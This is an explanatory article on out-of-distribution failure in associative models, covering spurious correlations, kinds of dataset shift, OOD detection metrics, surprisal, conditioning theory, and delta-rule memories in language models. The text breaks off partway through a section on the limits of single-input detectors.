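# Out-of-distribution failure in associative models: how broken correlations are detected and missed

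## What it means for a learned correlation to break

A machine-learning model makes predictions from regularities in the examples it was trained on, called its training data. Out-of-distribution failure is the loss of accuracy when those regularities no longer hold where people use the model. The distribution is a probability distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each correct answer goes with it. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise.

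Suppose someone trains an image classifier on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand. Of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" classifies 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, so a model can reach 95% accuracy while ignoring the animals. On a desert farm where every cow stands on sand, the same rule gets every cow wrong. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the thought experiment behind this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their version, a neural network sorts green landscapes from beige ones and so fails on easy pictures of cows on beaches.

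The link between cows and grassy backgrounds is a spurious correlation, a regularity that predicts the answer in training but does not determine it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Ordinary training does not check for this. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce error on the pooled examples, and the model can rely on any correlation that reduces that error. The result is an associative model, one that predicts from statistical regularities in its data and has no built-in representation of what causes what. If the weights no longer change while the model is in use, it is also a frozen model.

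The 50 exceptions in the training set do offer a clue that the background is not the animal. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes this point with an example in which grass lies behind 80% of the cows. Some cow pictures have no grass, so the grass cannot be the cow. Arjovsky and colleagues look for the clue by comparing sources. If grass lies behind 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link is strong but unstable. Shuffling the two collections together, a common practice, discards that information. How easy each feature is to learn also matters. In the numerical cow-and-camel problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the background matches the animal with probability 95%, 97% and 99% in the three environments, and the animal's signal is harder to learn because it is a hundred times fainter than the background's.

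A model can use the animal's shape and still misidentify the animal. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits a classifier's probability for an answer into a factor for core features such as shape, a factor for attributes such as background, and a factor for how common the class is. In the example, the two classes are equally common, and grass favors "cow" by 19 to 1 (475 pictures against 25), while sand favors "camel" by the same margin. Suppose the shape in a photograph favors "cow" by 10 to 1, and the ratios for shape and background can be multiplied. The odds for "cow" are then 190 to 1 on grass but 10 to 19 on sand, where the model answers "camel" with a probability of about 66%. Real classifiers also make mistakes of this kind. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors that leading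 models of the time made on pictures of artifacts.

### Kinds of shift

If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, then P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) classifies differences between training and use by which of these quantities changes.

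In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a farm's camera starts to run at night, a day-to-night change like the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). The pictures get darker, but the correct label for a cow is still "cow". If all 1,000 training pictures show daylight, an observer can notice the change from one night photograph. If 5% of the training pictures show dusk and 40% of the new ones do, no single photograph is unusual, and the observer needs many to notice the change.

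Label shift changes the class frequencies, P(Y), but not what each class looks like, as when camels come to make up 90% of the herd. The background rule is still 95% accurate because it misclassifies 5% of each class. Detecting this shift also takes many inputs.

Semantic shift means that inputs come from classes the model never trained on. For example, a classifier whose only two outputs are other animals will mislabel a goat. In the formal definition in *OODBench* (2026), the training and test labels have no member in common, so every new class had zero probability in training. One photograph is enough in principle to detect the shift, since a goat looks like neither animal, but the system has to represent whatever makes it look different. A rule based only on the background can't distinguish a goat on grass from a cow on grass.

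In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose the training labels counted zebu, which are humped cattle, as cows, and a new registrar files every humped animal under "camel". The photographs don't change, so no number of them will reveal the shift. An observer needs the correct labels or notice of the change from the registrar. Tasche (2023) notes that input data cannot distinguish two joint distributions of inputs and labels if their inputs are distributed identically. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called concept shift the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled.

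Researchers still use these names inconsistently. *A unifying view* noted in 2012 that authors used one name for different things. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and answer, which is concept shift in the terms above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same term for a change in a hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism. It also warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable.

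The desert farm shows how easy that mistake is. If X is the whole photograph, moving cows onto sand is a covariate shift, because a cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow both in training and on the farm. If X is only the background, the move changes P(Y|X), because sand went with "cow" 5% of the time in training and goes with it every time on a farm that keeps only cows. P(X) changes too, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered shifts in both P(X) and P(Y|X) impossible to solve at the time. A shift that looks mild to someone who considers the whole photograph can therefore be of the worst kind for a model that uses only part of it.

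### Familiar parts in a rare combination

Sand appears in 500 of the training pictures and cows appear in 500, but they appear together in only 25. A broken correlation is easiest to miss in a case like a cow on sand, where both parts are familiar and only the pairing is unusual.

*Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, treats a broken correlation as a form of subpopulation shift, in which the data is a mixture of groups whose proportions change. In training, cows on grass and camels on sand make up 47.5% of the images each, and cows on sand and camels on grass 2.5% each. On the desert farm, every image is a cow on sand. A model that classifies by background was already wrong about every image in the two small groups during training, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, was zero. Its 95% average accuracy concealed this. Real datasets can be this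 lopsided. In Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird images for studying spurious correlations, the largest group has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest has 56.

An observer who represents the animal and the background separately, and has a record of how often they go together, can detect the break from one photograph of a cow on sand. An observer with access only to backgrounds learns nothing from that photograph, since half the training pictures show sand. Many photographs help this second observer a little. If 20 in a row show sand, the chance of that under the training distribution is about one in a million, so the backgrounds have clearly changed. But a farm that keeps only camels would produce the same 20 backgrounds, and there the rule that sand means camel would be always or nearly always right. This observer needs the correct answers to distinguish that farm from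 one that keeps cows on sand.

By convention, research on OOD detection mostly excludes broken correlations. *COOkeD* (2025) states that the aim is to identify semantic shift, and it treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) likewise counts an image as OOD only if it contains none of the known classes. If cow is a known class, a detector is therefore correct not to flag an image of a cow on sand, even when the classifier labels it "camel".

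The convention exists because a detector that rejected every unfamiliar setting would leave the classifier no chance to generalize. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) accept exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical images, where it can make sense to reject anything that departs from the training inputs. Their survey also excludes contextual anomalies, which are odd only where they occur, much like a cow on sand.

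For models that link images to text, such as CLIP, the meaning of OOD has moved further from unfamiliarity. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, regardless of what CLIP was trained on. If the user lists only "cow" and "camel", a goat is OOD even if CLIP was trained on thousands of goat images.

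### Prediction error and surprisal

A prediction error is the difference between what a learner predicted and what then occurred. When the learner predicts probabilities, a common measure of this error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred. With a base 2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits, and each halving adds one more. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, show that for discrete outcomes surprisal always rises and falls with the simpler error 1 − p, where p is the probability of what occurred, although surprisal has no upper limit and 1 − p never exceeds 1.

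A background model whose probabilities match the training data gives "cow" 95% on grass and 5% on sand. When the label "cow" arrives, its surprisal is 0.07 bits on grass and 4.3 bits on sand. The average surprisal per label is about 0.29 bits on the training set and 4.3 bits on the desert farm, a fifteenfold rise. Detecting this rise requires correct labels, which a classifier in use often doesn't receive. A model that forecasts the next item in a sequence can detect it more easily because the item soon arrives.

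Surprisal also depends on what the model assigns probabilities to. For the photograph of a cow on sand, the background alone has a surprisal of 1 bit, the same as a grass background would. The pairing of animal and background has 5.3 bits, compared with 1.1 for a cow on grass. A system therefore computes an unusually high surprisal for the photograph if it models the pairing, but not if it models only backgrounds.

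High surprisal does not by itself mean that an expectation has failed. Every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a surprisal of exactly 10 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare 18 definitions of surprise, and one of them, the Bayes Factor surprise, deals with this problem. It divides the observation's probability under the learner's initial beliefs by its probability under the current beliefs. The ratio is large only when a change in the world would explain the observation better than the current beliefs do.

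### How to grade a detector

An OOD detector computes a detector score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input. Here, a higher score means a more unusual input. Suppose 20 ordinary photographs of cows and camels get the scores 1 to 20, one each, and four photographs of goats get 9, 16, 22 and 30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one, with a tie counting as half. Four OOD inputs and 20 ordinary photographs give 80 pairs to compare. The goat at 9 outranks eight photographs and ties with one, which makes 8.5. The goat at 16 gets 15.5 in the same way, and the other two OOD inputs outrank all 20. The total is 64 out of 80, so the AUROC is 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

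FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Here the threshold has to accept 19 of the 20 ordinary photographs, so everything up to a score of 19 passes, including the goats at 9 and 16, and FPR95 is 50%. FPR stands for "false positive rate". By convention, familiar inputs are the positives, so a false positive here is a missed goat, not a false alarm.

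A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 can therefore miss half the goats. Neither measure depends on how rare goats are. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a goat, then among 100,000 photographs this detector flags 50 of the 100 goats and about 5,000 cows and camels, so roughly one in a hundred flagged photographs shows a goat.

### Three senses of registering a violation

Modirshanechi and colleagues give the example of a person who expects a warm morning from the weather forecast, opens the curtains and finds snow. The surprise might lie in the failed expectation, or in the need to trust the forecast less from now on. The person may also act on it, for example by warning the neighbors. "Registering" a violated expectation can mean any of these three things, and the differences matter more for machines because one so often happens without the others.

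A system registers a violation, in the sense of having a signal, if the mismatch changes some quantity inside it, even if nobody reads that quantity. The quantity might be a surprisal, a detector score or a pattern in the features (the numbers in a network's inner layers that represent an input).

Registering in the sense of change means that the system's weights, beliefs or later predictions are different afterwards. Bayesian surprise, another of the 18 definitions, measures this as the distance between the system's beliefs before and after an observation. If those beliefs are all in the weights of a frozen model, the distance is zero however high the surprisal. Any change then has to happen in something else that the system carries forward, such as a language model's input text.

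The remaining sense is acting or reporting. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that a detector's alarm can trigger a request for human intervention, a move to a safe state, or a refusal to predict. In the driving example from Yang and colleagues' survey, the car issues a warning and hands control to the driver.

A model that engineers retrain every night on fresh labels may adapt to the desert farm without anyone learning that something was wrong. A frozen classifier with a detector attached may flag the same cow repeatedly and still misclassify it. The frozen background rule computes exactly the same numbers for a cow on sand as for a camel on sand, so nothing it computes can reveal the error. The model that also uses shape still labels the cow "camel", but with a probability of 66%, compared with 99.5% for a camel on sand whose shape is equally clear. The lower probability is a signal, but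 it leads to no action unless someone has set a threshold, such as having the system abstain whenever its top probability is below 90%.

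## Whether an associative learner can register a violated expectation

Psychologists studied violated expectations in animals long before engineers studied them in image classifiers. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. On the simplest theory, learning depends only on pairing, and the link between cue and outcome grows every time the two occur together. Such a learner could not register a violated expectation, because it does not compare the outcome it expected with the one that occurred.

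Leon Kamin's blocking experiments of the late 1960s count against that theory. Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted an electric shock. He then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock, and tested the light alone. The rats showed little fear of the light, while rats that had skipped the first stage feared it strongly. Both groups had seen the light paired with the shock equally often, but for the first group the noise already predicted the shock.

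People show a similar effect. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* (Thorwart and Livesey, 2016) describes a version in which participants first learn that apples give a patient an allergic reaction. They then see that the patient also reacts to apples and beans together, and to carrots and dates together. Participants often rate beans as a less likely cause than carrots or dates, although all three foods preceded the reaction equally often.

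### Learning from prediction error

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with one equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is a cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. The outcome's value, λ, is 1 here if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, which is the learner's prediction, and λ − ΣV is the prediction error. The cue's salience α and the outcome's learning rate β together determine how much of the error one trial corrects.

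With αβ = 0.3 and a single cue, three trials with the outcome and one without it go like this:

| Trial | Prediction | Outcome | Error | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 0 | −0.657 | 0.460 |

The error on trial 4 signals that the expected outcome did not occur, and V drops in response. The equation therefore covers two senses of registering a violation, signaling it and changing because of it, but has no term for reporting it.

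The largest error in the table comes on trial 1, when the learner had no expectation to violate. The equation does not distinguish having no prediction from predicting that nothing will happen, so a large error can mean either that something is new or that a learned correlation has broken. The sign helps in this simple case, since an error can be negative only if the learner predicted more than it got.

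Blocking occurs because the error depends on the summed strength of all the cues present. After eight pairings with shock, the noise has a strength of 1 − 0.7⁸, or 0.942. When the light joins it, the error is 0.058, and each cue gains 0.017 on the first joint trial. The light's strength never exceeds 0.029, however long the joint training lasts. Without the earlier noise training, it would approach 0.5.

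Error-driven learning can preserve a spurious correlation. Suppose a learner already predicts "cow" from grass and now sees only cows on grass. Its error is close to zero, so the animal's shape gains almost no associative strength. Cows on sand would produce the errors needed to learn the shape, but only if the learner then receives the correct label, as Kamin's rats always received the shock.

Human blocking is weaker evidence for this mechanism than it looks, because people also reason about causes. Thorwart and Livesey describe an experiment by Waldmann and Holyoak in which every participant saw the same cues and outcomes. One group read that the cues caused an emotional response in observers, and the other read that the cues were symptoms of a disease. The second group rated the critical cue higher, although a rule that uses only the pairings would predict the same rating for both groups.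 The experiment had no control cues for blocking, but the causal story also changed the effect in several later experiments.

Researchers can strengthen blocking just by telling people that the effects of two causes add up. People can then infer that beans are harmless if apples and beans together cause no worse a reaction than apples alone. This inference depends on a causal assumption that the pairings of foods and reactions do not supply, a gap that Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy makes precise. Thorwart and Livesey still think people plausibly have an associative system alongside their reasoning, and they cite evidence that prediction error is important to blocking and perhaps causes it.

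### Surprise and later attention

A violated expectation can also affect how quickly an animal learns afterwards. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that surprise raises a cue's associability, which is how readily the animal learns about it and amounts to the attention the cue gets. Associability depends on the size of recent errors, |λ − ΣV|, regardless of sign. A cue that predicted its outcome at 0.657 and was followed by nothing would have an associability of 0.657, while one that predicted its outcome at 0.942 and was followed by that outcome would have an associability of 0.058. The animal would then learn about the first cue about eleven times as readily.

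On this theory, surprise leaves a trace that outlasts the trial, but the trace does not show why the errors were large. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) added a running record of each cue's error to the memory of a small neural network. In one test, half the cues had a new outcome at every presentation. The other half kept the same outcome, but the network observed it through random noise. Ideally, the network would learn quickly about the changing cues and slowly about the stable ones. A version given the correct type of each cue had recall accuracy 0.072 higher than a network with no error record.

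With heavy noise (a standard deviation of 0.35), the record of past errors brought no gain, because noise around a stable outcome raised the recorded errors much as a changing outcome did. When Qiao cut the noise to 0.10, the record helped in all ten repetitions, but only by 0.0033, about a seventh of the gain that perfect knowledge would have brought. The ten coin tosses from the previous section pose the same problem.

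### Extinction does not always erase

In extinction, a cue keeps appearing without its outcome and the response fades. With a learning rate of 0.3, the Rescorla–Wagner equation removes 30% of the remaining strength on each such trial. A strength of 0.657 falls to 0.038 after eight trials, and the equation keeps no record of the earlier value.

Animals can keep an old expectation after their behavior changes. An extinguished response can return after a delay (spontaneous recovery) or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the association (renewal). Qiao cites a 2004 paper by Mark Bouton for the usual interpretation, that extinction stores a competing memory tied to its context and leaves the original in place. If so, an animal can register a violation, behave differently for weeks, and still have the old expectation. Testing the animal where the response was extinguished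 would not reveal the old expectation.

### Telling new patterns from old

An associative memory can also signal whether it has stored the present input before, which is a cruder signal than prediction error. *In search of a recognition memory engram* (2015) reviews evidence that recognition involves at least two separable processes in the brain. Familiarity discrimination detects only whether one has met an item before, while recollection brings back its context and associations.

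The Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory, shows how much these two tasks can differ. It has N units, each in state +1 or −1, with a connection between every pair. Each stored pattern strengthens the connection between two units that agree in it and weakens the connection between two that differ. The energy of a state is E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is the state of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit j, which can be negative. The energy is low when units with positive connections mostly agree and units with negative connections mostly differ.

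A Hopfield network stores patterns at low points of its energy function. If it starts from a damaged pattern, its units switch one at a time until the network reaches the nearest low point, which restores the original. With the classical storage rule, a network of N units can recall up to about 0.14N patterns, according to *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* (2026).

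Rafal Bogacz and Malcolm Brown, who modeled familiarity discrimination in the early 2000s, in effect used the network's energy as a detector score. The network computes the energy of the input without having to restore anything, and a threshold separates old inputs from new ones.

Recognizing a stored pattern is much easier than recalling it. Suppose the patterns are random and the storage rule divides every connection strength by N, the number of units. A stored pattern then has an energy of about −N/2 and a new one about 0, and interference from P stored patterns gives both energies a standard deviation of about √(P/2). With 1,000 units and 23,000 stored patterns, the stored patterns average −500 and the standard deviation is 107, so a threshold at −250 misclassifies only about 1% of each kind. The same network could recall only about 140 patterns. More generally, *Attractor Metabolic Networks*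 gives recall capacity as 0.138N, while familiarity capacity grows with N².

Broken correlations are harder to detect. When an input joins half of one stored pattern to half of another, as with a cow on sand, each half contributes −125 in the 1,000-unit network. The total is −250, exactly at the threshold, so the network would classify about half of such inputs as new. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more stored patterns.

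Familiarity is also the wrong thing to measure for many purposes, since a new photograph of a cow on grass is unfamiliar to the memory but violates no expectation. The calculation also assumed that inputs don't resemble one another, but real inputs do. In a related kind of memory, Qiao found that a common preprocessing step left inputs with an average similarity of 0.685, where 1 means identical, and the memory could then reconstruct only one item faithfully.

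Energy registers novelty only in the sense of having a signal, since computing it changes nothing in the network.

### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson would not have called any of this surprise. In his essay "Rational Animals", he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket and then finding the pocket empty. To be surprised, he would have to be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. Just giving up the belief would not be enough. Surprise therefore requires the concept of a belief as something that can be true or false.

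Davidson uses this as one step in an argument that animals do not think. He argues that a creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, so it must have the concept of belief, which requires grasping that the world can differ from what it believes. He holds that creatures get this idea by communicating about a world they share, so only creatures with language have beliefs. He admits that he does not know how to prove the step from communication to the idea of objective truth, and offers an analogy with triangulation instead.

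Davidson's argument covers only the reporting sense of registering, not the other two, and it defines reporting strictly, as a judgment about one's own earlier belief. He allows that a creature without thought can discriminate between stimuli, generalize and change its behavior as it learns. By his standard, the rat in Kamin's experiment would not count as surprised, though it may be startled.

Roskies (2015) replies in *Davidson on Believers* that the argument fails on each plausible reading of "concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to others, which many psychologists think children can't do until about the age of four. Two-year-olds clearly have beliefs and express them, so having beliefs can't require the concept. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false belief much earlier. If so, they have the concept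 before they have language, and the premise that the concept requires language is false.

On a weaker reading, having the concept only means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. In discussing this reading, Roskies cites experiments in which infants look longer at unexpected events. In a study by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put one toy and then another behind a screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys respond similarly in such experiments. Neither infants nor monkeys have language, so Roskies concludes that surprise does not require it.

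On an intermediate reading, the concept is an ability to see others as having beliefs that explain what they do. Roskies grants that this ability might need language and leaves the question to experiment, but sees no clear argument that a creature must have the ability before it can believe anything.

The reply is weakest in what it infers from longer looking. Roskies argues that an infant must in some sense note the mismatch and give what it sees priority over what it expected. The Rescorla–Wagner equation meets both conditions, since it computes the mismatch, λ − ΣV, and always moves the prediction toward the outcome. If meeting them is enough for a concept of objective truth, a program that runs the equation has one too; otherwise, looking times alone don't show that infants have one. Roskies also mentions unpublished work in which Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of the experiments.

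Another reply to Davidson does not rely on infants. Critics hold that surprise may be sufficient for thought, but that he never showed it to be necessary. His argument still identifies a real distinction for associative models, between a large error inside the model and a representation with the content "my earlier prediction was false".

### Sutton and Patel on language models

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which studies how systems learn from reward through trial and error. He made a different objection in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Large language models, he said, "will not be surprised by what happens next". His reason was that they make no adjustment in response to unexpected events, rather than that they lack a concept of belief.

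Sutton combined this claim about change with another about what the models predict. Patel pointed out that a model will give a prediction if asked what a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer the question well, but denied that it had a prediction in any substantive sense. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) was such a prediction, Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action rather than a forecast of how the world will respond.

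That reply works better for text a model writes than for text it reads. When a language model reads a user's message or a program's output, it can assign a probability to each token before reading it, which gives each token a surprisal. Researchers have measured such signals in language and video models. A signal is therefore available even if no later step uses it.

Patel answered that models adjust within a context, the text they are processing. A model may start on a mathematics problem, write that its approach is wrong, and try another. Sutton did not accept this as an answer. Later in the interview he said that in a continual-learning system, new information "just goes into the weights".

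Much of the dispute is about where a change has to happen to count as registering a violated expectation. A frozen language model can change only through the text in its context, and it loses the change when that context is gone.

Patel conceded this limit a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He wrote that most of the computing power devoted to a language model goes into using it, and that the model learns nothing while it is being used. He still thought that learning within a context resembled continual learning, and that developers might extend it, for example by letting a model start its own fine-tuning (further training on selected data). He had heard from researchers that simply fine-tuning a model on everything it observes does not work well.

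### Memories that correct errors during use

Some language models have a memory that an error-correcting rule updates as they process text, so Sutton's claim can be tested on them directly. In a standard transformer, each token produces a key, which works like an address, and a value, which is the content stored there. The model keeps all the keys and values within its context. A new token's query retrieves a mixture of values, with the most weight on those whose keys match it best. This method, softmax attention, takes a lot of computation for long texts. Linear attention compresses the keys and values into one matrix of fixed size, here called M.

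The simplest linear attention adds every new pair to M, much like the theory that pairing does all the work. DeltaNet corrects M instead. It first looks up what M returns for the current key k, which is Mk. It then subtracts this from the new value v and writes only part of the difference. Qiao proves that this update and the Rescorla–Wagner equation are the same rule, extended to outcomes that consist of many numbers:

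| | Rescorla–Wagner | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | the stimuli present | key k |
| Outcome | λ | value v |
| Prediction | ΣV | Mk |
| Error | λ − ΣV | v − Mk |
| Learning rate | αβ | β |
| Update | ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV) | ΔM = β(v − Mk)kᵀ |

The final kᵀ directs the correction to the part of the matrix that the current key addresses. With a key of length 1 and a β of 0.3, three presentations of the value 1 bring the stored prediction to 0.657, and a value of 0 then produces an error of −0.657, as in the conditioning example. If the memory already returns the right value, the error is zero and M does not change, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) lists among the rule's advantages. In 1981 Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the Rescorla–Wagner equation was the delta rule, an engineering rule from 1960 that gives DeltaNet its name.

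So "they will not change" is false of such a network in the most literal way. A matrix inside it changes with each token, and by an amount that depends on the error. The harder question is whether this makes the whole network behave as though an expectation had failed. Qiao trained small models on general association tasks and then put them through conditioning experiments that they had never encountered in training:

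| Result in trained one-layer models | Adding only | DeltaNet | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking index (0 = none) | 0.020 | 0.259 | 0.006 |
| Share of the old association left after a new outcome replaced it | 0.689 | 0.065 | 0.676 |
| Response lost after the outcome stopped coming | 0.3% | 13.9% | 94.2% |

When a new outcome replaced the old one, DeltaNet behaved as the equation predicts, keeping only 6.5% of the original association. The other two kept about two-thirds and returned a blend of the old and new outcomes. But when the outcome stopped, DeltaNet lost 13.9% of its response, compared with 97% for the equation alone in Qiao's calculations. It lost 9.3% even when unrelated pairs replaced the trials without an outcome. Softmax attention, which has no error term in its memory, lost nearly all of its response. An error-correcting memory is therefore neither necessary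 nor sufficient for a network to change its output much after an omission.

Softmax attention also showed renewal. Qiao trained an association alongside one context token, extinguished it alongside another, and tested it with the first. The response recovered by 38.8% in one-layer models and 43.8% in two-layer models, beyond what the cue and context would produce separately. Models with an error-correcting memory showed no such effect in 18 of 21 cases. Softmax attention keeps the original tokens, so it can still retrieve the old association, whereas DeltaNet overwrites it. On this test, softmax attention matched animal behavior more closely than DeltaNet did, and DeltaNet behaved more like the equation that fails to describe animals.

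DeltaNet's corrections are also narrow. If A and B together precede an outcome, and A alone then precedes it many times, a person might conclude that B was never needed. DeltaNet leaves B's strength unchanged because B is absent when A's later errors arise, or increases it if the two keys overlap. Qiao shows that MesaNet, which solves for the best fit to all the pairs so far, does lower B's strength, in one calculation from 0.5 to nearly 0. Two memories can therefore both be designed to reduce prediction error and still differ in which associations a new observation changes.

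### Forgetting, momentum and "surprise"

DeltaNet corrects one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear a memory full of outdated ones. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) added a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole memory before each correction. In the paper's test of retrieving a pass-key from 8,000 tokens of text, Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8%, compared with 98.8% for DeltaNet and 30.4% for Mamba2, which has a gate but no error correction. On a harder version with long identifiers in 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 27.6%, DeltaNet 22.4% and Mamba2 4.6%.

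The gate makes the error harder to interpret, because some of the error comes from forgetting rather than from a violated expectation. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that Gated DeltaNet measures its error against the memory after decay, and that the decay affects every association at once. With a constant gate of 0.9 and a β of 0.3, the prediction for a perfectly reliable pairing would settle at 0.73, leaving an error of 0.27 every time.

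*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, describes an architecture that explicitly uses surprise, based on the observation that people remember events that violate their expectations. The architecture's memory is a small neural network that keeps learning while the model is in use. For each token, the model computes the loss ‖M(k) − v‖², the squared distance between what the memory returns for the key k and the value v it should store. The gradient of this loss, which gives the direction and size of the correction, is the "momentary surprise".

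Titans then adds a fraction of the previous update, the "past surprise". Behrouz and colleagues included it because the tokens after a surprising event may matter even if they are not themselves surprising. If the fraction is one half and one token moves the memory by 0.4, the next two tokens move it by 0.2 and 0.1 even if their own errors are zero. A forgetting gate counteracts this accumulation. Without the gate and the past surprise, and with a matrix in place of the small network, the update reduces to the delta rule.

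The word "surprise" overstates what the formula in Titans measures. The key and the value both come from the current token, so the error shows how badly the memory links two representations of that token, not how badly the model predicted what would happen next. Sutton's other complaint, that the prediction is about the wrong thing, could therefore still apply. A fact that is merely new also produces a large gradient, as the first trial did in the conditioning table. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found that the original paper came without code and left several choices unclear, which made the design hard to check.

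Later designs mostly refine the correction. *ATLAS* (2025) measures surprise over a stretch of context, whereas earlier memories used only the current token. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate controls for erasing old content and writing new content, and *MDN* (2026) adds momentum to the delta rule. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) calls v − Mk a "value-prediction error". Two large language models from 2025, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine softmax attention with layers that use versions of the delta rule. Qiao's experiments used models of one or two layers, so they do not establish how these much larger hybrid models respond to a broken association.

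None of this gives a model the lasting change that Sutton wanted. *ATLAS* notes that typically nothing learned this way carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". If a delta-rule model reads that a humped animal now counts as a camel, it can overwrite the old link for the rest of that text. When its memory is cleared for a new text, it starts again from the old link because its trained weights have not changed.

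These designs don't report the error either. A delta layer computes the error, v − Mk, for every token, and a monitoring program could record it. But a large value could come from a new fact, a decayed memory or a regularity that has stopped holding, and the program would need other evidence to tell which.

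## What can and cannot be detected in principle

A delta-rule memory can compute its error because it receives the value it should have returned a moment later. A detector attached to a frozen classifier usually receives only the input. Some broken correlations cannot be detected from the input alone, and detecting the others requires an assumption about what kind of break to expect.

### A change that inputs cannot reveal

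In pure concept shift, the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs does not, as when the new registrar files humped cattle under "camel". A detector that sees one input at a time flags any input X that falls in some set A. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 5%, so that P(X ∈ A) = 0.05 under the training distribution. The shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so the detector still flags 5% of inputs afterwards. The flag rate stays the same at every other threshold too, so the detector's AUROC for separating shifted inputs from training inputs is exactly 0.5.

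The same argument applies to detectors that look at many photographs together. It also applies to detectors that use the classifier's confidence or features, because a frozen model computes both from the input. A detector that flagged every humped animal would have flagged them under the old registrar too.

In practice, a change in the answers may come with a small change in the inputs. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. A detector that uses only the inputs and has a 5% false-alarm rate can flag at most 5% + d of the new inputs, or 7% when d = 0.02. Even the extra flags may come from something unrelated to the change in the answers, such as the registrar's new camera. This limit does not apply to monitors that compare predictions with correct answers.

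### One input at a time

A shift that does change the inputs can still get past a given detector, most simply when all the new inputs come from the set the detector accepts. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any detector score computed from a single input, some different distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the training distribution. No threshold on that score can then tell the two apart better than chance. The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score, as they normally do when one number summarizes a whole photograph.

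Their example uses pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, the bell curve extended to a plane. The score is the logarithm of the probability density, which here depends only on a point's distance from the center. Zhang and colleagues construct two other distributions:

- For Q, they flip the sign of x₂ whenever the two numbers have opposite signs. The point (3, −4) becomes (3, 4), still at distance 5.
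- For R, they move each point to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance. The same point becomes about (3.54, 3.54).

Both produce the same scores as the original Gaussian, although R occupies a single line.

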